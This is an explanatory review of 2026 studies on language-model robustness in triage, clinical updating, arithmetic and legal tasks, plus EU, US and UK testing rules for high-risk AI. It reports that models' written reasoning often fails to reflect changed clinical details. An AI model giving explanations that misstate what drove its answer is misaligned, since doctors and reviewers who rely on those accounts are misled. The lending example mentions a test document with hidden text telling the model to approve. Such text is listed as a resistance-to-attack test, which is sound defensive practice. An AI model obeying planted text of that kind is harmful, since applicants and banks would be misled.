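When information arrives gradually, a model may settle on an answer early and fail to revise it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in emergency triage, where a nurse asks why the patient has come (the chief complaint) and then collects the history and vital signs. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in each of 425 simulated conversations. The first rating came after four turns, which cover the chief complaint.

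The score was a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i,j) / Σ(i − j)² E(i,j)

O(i,j) is the observed share of cases in which the model's rating was i and the correct level was j, and E(i,j) is the share expected by chance. Confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as an error of one level. With the completed hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and no higher at the end than after the first four turns.

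The team then altered the conversations to find out which parts the ratings depended on.

| Change | Effect on agreement with the correct level |
|---|---|
| Remove the opening complaint | Shifted by 0.02 to 0.21, and the shift lasted |
| Move the complaint to the end | Same as removal until the end, then back to baseline |
| Remove later turns | Almost none |
| Shuffle the turns | Shifted for every model at every point |

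When the complaint was moved to the end, agreement returned to baseline once it appeared. The move should have had a lasting effect if the models simply favoured whatever came first. The complaint's content therefore matters wherever it stands, although the effect of shuffling shows that order has some influence too. "Anchoring" may be a misleading name for this behaviour, which is mainly neglect of everything except the complaint.

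The neglected turns contained useful information. Three clinicians read 50 of the conversations, could wait as long as they liked before rating, and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Under the same rules, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, GPT-5.5 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.215. The clinicians' agreement would be surprisingly high in real triage. It may be so high here because a language model wrote the conversations from records with a known urgency level and made the clues plainer than a patient would.

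GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also list warning signs from the later turns when asked, so finding the signs was not the main obstacle. Srirag and colleagues argue that the models fail to combine the evidence. They cite the probability that the four open models gave to the correct level, which typically fell by a factor of 2 to 6 as the conversation went on. This support is weaker than it appears, because the average can also fall this much if a model only grows more confident in its ratings, both wrong and right. Neither better prompts nor turning on the models' reasoning solved the problem.

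Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested another kind of anchor, the model's own earlier estimate. Using intensive-care records, they asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current evidence the same and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. When they raised that estimate from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26.2 percentage points.

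Some change in the model's estimate is reasonable, since an earlier assessment may reflect information that the current snapshot lacks. In ordinary use, however, showing Qwen3-8B its earlier estimate increased the error in 46.2% of 4,580 assessments and reduced it in 30.3%. The model was also barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk to begin with. Seven other models of 4 to 32 billion parameters showed the same tendency to varying degrees. A hospital that includes a model's last note in its next prompt should compare the results with a run that leaves the note out.

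### Differences that the text does not record

Accuracy can also fall in a new population even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose patients in two towns send identical messages about sore throats, and a tool advises all of them to stay at home. This advice is right for 90% of patients in the first town but 70% in the second, which has an outbreak of scarlet fever that nobody mentions.

The standard correction weights each old case by how common its text is in the new population relative to the old one. Here the texts are equally common in both towns, so every weight is 1 and the estimate for the second town is still 90%. The correction fails because of what statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Exposure to scarlet fever affects the right answer and differs between the towns, but does not appear in the messages.

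Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give two ways in which it arises with language models. The missing fact may lie outside the text, as in the example. Or the text may contain it, but the numerical summary that the correction uses has lost it. They then derive a limit on how bad the true error could be:

worst-case error = adjusted error + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

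Analysts can estimate σ and ν from the data. σ measures how poorly the observed text predicts the model's errors, and ν measures how uneven the weights are. The other three describe the hidden factors. C_Y measures how much these factors would improve the prediction of errors, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects coincide.

In the example, the adjusted error is 0.10, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1. To reach the true error of 0.30, the product of the three unknown terms would have to be about 0.67. Nobody could learn that number from the messages alone. As a guide, an analyst can hide a known variable and see how much the estimate moves, but the unknown variables may have a larger effect.

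Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems, and on models that judged product reviews, emotion and hate speech, so its value in medicine, law and finance remains untested. The ordinary correction overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on altered mathematics problems. The overestimate was larger when the alteration changed a problem's logic than when it changed only surface details. Contamination may be one of the hidden variables, since the team expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training, and a problem's text doesn't show whether a model has seen it.

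They also trained models to do well in the worst case. This improved the results up to a point, but assuming even stronger hidden factors made them worse. A sample of local cases with confirmed answers is a better remedy where a hospital can afford one. With 200 such cases, a hospital in the second town could estimate the model's error rate there to within about 6 percentage points.

### Tracing a flip inside the model

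All these explanations rest on comparing inputs with outputs. Researchers can also inspect an open model's internal calculations, as Han and colleagues did in April 2026 with 677 pairs of school arithmetic problems. They changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", and tested three models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A model of this kind processes text through about 30 layers. The team converted the intermediate values at each layer into a provisional next word and noted the first layer where this word differed between the original and edited problems. They also used a method called activation patching, in which they copied values from the original run into the edited run, one layer at a time, to see whether this restored the right answer.

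| Model | Right answers that turned wrong | Restored by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

The first column gives a share of all 677 pairs, and the last gives the share of failures that the most successful permanent fix corrected. In Llama-3-8B, changing the values at a single layer usually restored the answer, so the failure could usually be traced to one layer. In the other two models, the failure seemed to be spread over many layers. Problems whose answers flipped diverged earlier on average in all three models, but the signal was weak. The team's best predictor ranked a flipped problem above a stable one 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

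The number edits turned 63.1% of Mistral-7B's answers from right to wrong, so the model answered at most 36.9% of the edited problems correctly. That is a very large loss for writing "dollars" instead of a dollar sign, so it is worth checking whether the program that read the answers handled both formats equally well.

Similar failures can have different internal causes in models of similar size, which matters for medicine and law because a repair that works for one model may do little for another. Even the best repair left about 88% of the failures uncorrected. The experiment can't show that a triage or statute decision fails in the same way. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer and several steps where a slip can occur, whereas a triage decision may involve weighing symptoms with no calculation. Running the same patching test on paired patient messages that physicians had judged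 alike would check this directly.

The closest medical evidence is about missed hazards rather than edited inputs. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), language models' internal values distinguished dangerous cases from safe ones almost perfectly, but the models' triage answers were more than 50 percentage points worse at this. The best of four methods for adjusting the internal values corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. The gap between internal values and answers resembles the triage conversations, where models could list warning signs but did not use them well.

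### Whether the explanation reveals the cause

A doctor or judge usually can't inspect a model's layers but can read the reasoning it writes before its answer. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether that reasoning is a reliable guide. They used 14 models: nine open models, two open models trained to reason at length, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Researchers changed a clinical detail in an exam question, such as the patient's age or the severity of a symptom, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases, the written reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. For example, when "acute" mountain sickness was changed to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form. The reasoning reflected the edit and the answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

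The unchanged answers were not necessarily wrong, since the two clinicians who reviewed a sample never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the correct option. But the reasoning often still described the patient as they were before the edit. A model might take a new detail into account without repeating it, but a second language model that judged the texts by meaning put the rate of this error at 74.3%, so wording alone does not explain the result.

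Two further tests supported the finding. In the first, deleting or altering steps in the written reasoning and then letting the model continue changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models. In the second, nine open models were no more accurate when asked to reason step by step than when asked for the answer directly (the median difference was −0.4 points).

Neither test settles whether written reasoning affects the answer. The model could still see the question when it continued from the damaged reasoning, so it could have solved the problem again. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The 72.9% figure covers only the 11 open models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, because the team had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial models. In GPT-5.4, turning on a little reasoning sharply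 reduced the instability that gibberish caused, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that written reasoning never affects the answer.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it misleading, and decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the medicine. But a sound argument is poor evidence that the model's answer would have reflected a change in the facts. The clinicians also reviewed 75 answers that had changed after an edit, and both judged 10 of them harmful, including one that reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after a demographic swap.

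A reviewer can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose a lending tool rejects an application and the stated reason is that debts exceed 40% of income. The reviewer lowers the debts to 20% of income and runs the application several times. If the tool still rejects it and gives the same reason, the explanation was wrong for that application. If the tool now approves it, the debts did matter, but a factor missing from the explanation, such as the neighbourhood, may have mattered too.

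## What regulators require to be tested

Researchers voluntarily ran nearly all the tests described so far. Whether a company must run similar tests before selling a tool depends on the field and the country. The table covers the main regimes in the EU, the US and the UK.

| | Tests on altered or shifted inputs | Measure or threshold | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resilience to errors is a duty, but the Act names no test | None; the maker chooses and declares its own | Buyers see the declared levels; authorities can demand the full file |
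| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AI-enabled devices | Results for different patient groups, but no paired edits | No general one; settled device by device | FDA reviewers; the public gets a summary |
| US bank supervisors | Nothing specific to generative models | None | The bank's own staff, and examiners if they ask |
| UK bank supervisor | Varied conditions and sensitivity analysis | None; the bank sets its own | The bank's validators and board, and the supervisor if it asks |
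| Lawyers' professional duties | None; the lawyer checks the output | None | The lawyer; a court sees only the finished document |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires robustness only of "high-risk" systems. *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. A separate paragraph of the article covers deliberate attacks.

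In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match these two paragraphs to researchers' categories. They place shifted or noisy inputs under the first paragraph and inputs designed to fool the model under the second. On that reading, a patient's misspelled message falls under robustness, and hostile text planted in a court document under cybersecurity.

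They also point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance. The word could mean that average accuracy holds steady from month to month, or that the same case keeps getting the same answer. In the gibberish experiment, GPT-5.5 would have met only the first standard.

The Act sets no numerical threshold either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about the same by never detecting it. The Act does require makers to list and justify their metrics and to give the expected accuracy for relevant groups of people. Article 9 also requires them to test before sale, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. A maker who chose plain accuracy for the melanoma app would have to justify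 that choice in writing, but there are no written criteria for what counts as a good justification.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of this. A company that follows an officially adopted standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only the quality management standard as published, with the others still in development. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy and robustness standard to prescribe procedure and leave the hard choices to makers. That seems right, since the acceptable error rate for a triage tool can't be inferred from the rate for a credit tool.

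Most makers assess their own systems. They keep the technical file, which national authorities can request. The authorities can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Buyers get the declared accuracy in the instructions for use. Patients and borrowers have no general right to see the test results.

### Which medical, credit and judicial uses are high-risk

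A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as most software for diagnosis or treatment does under EU device law. Or its use may be on a list, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes:

- judging the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance
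- ranking emergency calls, and triaging emergency patients
- helping a judicial authority to research the facts and the law and apply one to the other

The last entry covers courts and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The list doesn't include a law firm's research tool or a chatbot that tells a tenant whether an eviction notice is valid, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to the tools in most of the legal experiments unless a court used them.

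The high-risk categories are narrower than their headings suggest. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May, and its help desk gives worked examples on its *Essential Services* page. A system that scores a mortgage applicant is high-risk, but one that helps the applicant fill in the form is not, even if it tells them how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. Tools that only value the house are also not high-risk.

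The experiments cast doubt on one exemption. In the Commission's example, a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is not high-risk, because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. But in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, machine-written summaries changed the advice that medical students gave. The exemption is safe only if officials read the original reports, and the authority presumably bought the tool to save them that work.

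### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them, largely because the standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit particular duties where existing product law gives equal protection.

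A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling that design without meeting the duties until it makes a significant change. A lender could therefore still be using an exempt system in 2029, built on a model from 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

### Medical devices and clinical chatbots in the United States

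The FDA reviews software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers test on data kept separate from the training data and representative of the intended patients, and report results for subgroups such as age, sex and race. These recommendations address distribution shift between populations, but they don't call for retesting each case with different wording. A device could therefore do equally well in every subgroup and still give different answers depending on a patient's tone.

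The FDA's draft guidance also recommends a plan for detecting changes in performance after release. Neither draft nor final guidance is binding, although reviewers can ask for missing evidence before they authorise a device. Manufacturers are legally required to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual rise in wrong advice may not produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

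The American system has no general pass mark for devices. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are as safe and effective as one already on sale. A maker can also get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including the tests that each update must pass. This plan is the closest the system comes to an agreed threshold for a model that keeps changing.

Many clinical chatbots never reach this review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

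1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and shows the guideline behind it can qualify for this exemption. One that advises patients directly can't, but the FDA regulates it only if its intended use makes it a device. OpenAI, for example, said at launch that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A general assistant may therefore answer the sore-throat message without any regulator having seen a test of its triage advice.

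The fourth condition depends on the doctor's ability to check the reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often did not reflect a changed clinical detail. A doctor can still compare the advice with the guideline and the patient's chart, but reading only the model's explanation would be a weak review.

### Bank supervisors in the United States and Britain

Until April 2026, American supervisors had the more useful text for this purpose. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from faulty or misused models, they told banks to check that a model was stable, test it over a range of input values, and find the conditions under which it became unreliable. A perturbation test would have fitted this description well, though the guidance set no pass mark.

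On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors replaced the earlier guidance, as the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But it excludes the models that this research is about. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the explanation: "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical credit score but not a language model that reads the same application.

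The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" even for the models it covers, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. The supervisors also plan to ask for information on generative models.

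Other laws still require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit and forbid it to discriminate, whatever kind of model it uses. But these laws concern decisions about real applicants. They don't require a bank to run anything like the mortgage audit before lending, and they don't set a numerical standard for judging output drift in its financial workflows.

The British approach is broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, published its model risk principles in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They define a model as a quantitative method that turns inputs into outputs, and they expressly allow both to be qualitative. This definition could cover a language model that reads a letter and writes a recommendation, and the principles do not exclude generative AI. However, they apply only to banks with permission to use their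 own models to calculate regulatory capital, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

These banks should test models on data from varied conditions and plausible future scenarios, and use sensitivity analysis to find where performance falls. Staff independent of the developers then validate the results. This is the clearest call for tests on shifted inputs in any of the five regimes, but it was written with economic change in mind, so a bank could follow it carefully without testing a model on reworded versions of an applicant's letter.

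### Lawyers' duties in place of product tests

No American or British regulator approves legal research tools before sale, and the lawyer who uses one is responsible for the result. The American Bar Association applied its existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Under those rules, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' secrets, supervise its use and avoid misleading a court. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. England's High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

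Under the American opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a larger set. This is sensible if the sample resembles the rest, but risky if it contains only standard terms, because the models in Arbel and Hoffman's study did far worse on clauses that departed from the usual default.

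Checking citations catches invented cases but would not catch the instability between runs that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. A lawyer would have to ask the same question again to notice it, and none of these duties expressly requires that. Someone without a lawyer has nobody to do this checking.

### What the maker of a lending assistant would have to show

Suppose a company starts selling an assistant to German banks in March 2028. It reads a consumer's payslips, bank statements and covering letter, then advises the loan officer to approve or refuse the loan. One bank refuses a loan if debt payments would exceed 35% of net income. The assistant is high-risk because it helps to judge an individual's creditworthiness.

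The first two columns below list the evidence and the source of the duty. The third gives one way to meet the duty, since the Act lets the maker choose the tests.

| Evidence | Articles | What the maker could show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with reasons for the metric | 11, 15 | Balanced accuracy, beside the score of a program that approves everyone |
| Accuracy for relevant groups | 11 | The same scores by age, sex and region |
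| Representative test data | 10 | Files from self-employed applicants, poor scans, letters in imperfect German |
| Thresholds fixed before testing | 9 | Rewording may change at most 1% of recommendations beyond the noise floor |
| Resilience to errors and inconsistencies | 15 | Repeated and padded files, and a payslip that contradicts the bank statement |
| Resistance to attack | 15 | A document with hidden text that tells the model to approve |
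| Checks for bias | 10 | The same file with a different neighbourhood |
| Human oversight | 14 | A trial in which officers must spot planted wrong recommendations |
| Monitoring after sale | 72 | A monthly random sample that officers decide again without seeing the recommendation |

The Act doesn't mention label-changing edits, but the accuracy claim would be weak without testing them. An applicant with €3,000 of net income and €1,000 of debt payments has a payment-to-income ratio of 33.3% and passes. If the payments rise to €1,100, the ratio is 36.7% and the assistant should recommend refusal. Such pairs on either side of the limit would show whether the assistant applies the policy or favours files that look respectable.

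The company would assess itself, because credit tools don't need an outside assessor. The bank would see the declared accuracy and the known limits. The authority that supervises the bank could ask for the test reports. A refused applicant could ask the bank to explain the assistant's role in the decision but would have no right to the reports.

The list gets much shorter if the facts change slightly. If the company sold the same design in November 2027, the high-risk duties would not apply until it significantly changed the design. If the assistant only helped applicants complete the form, it would not be high-risk. If a large American bank bought the full version, the new model risk guidance would not apply to it, but a British bank covered by the 2023 principles would probably have to add it to its list of models and have it validated.

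The company may also rent the assistant's language model from a supplier. If the model changed under the same name, as in Simpson and colleagues' study, the test reports would no longer describe the bank's assistant. The duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle would still apply. The company would therefore need a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice of changes, and would have to rerun the tests after each change.
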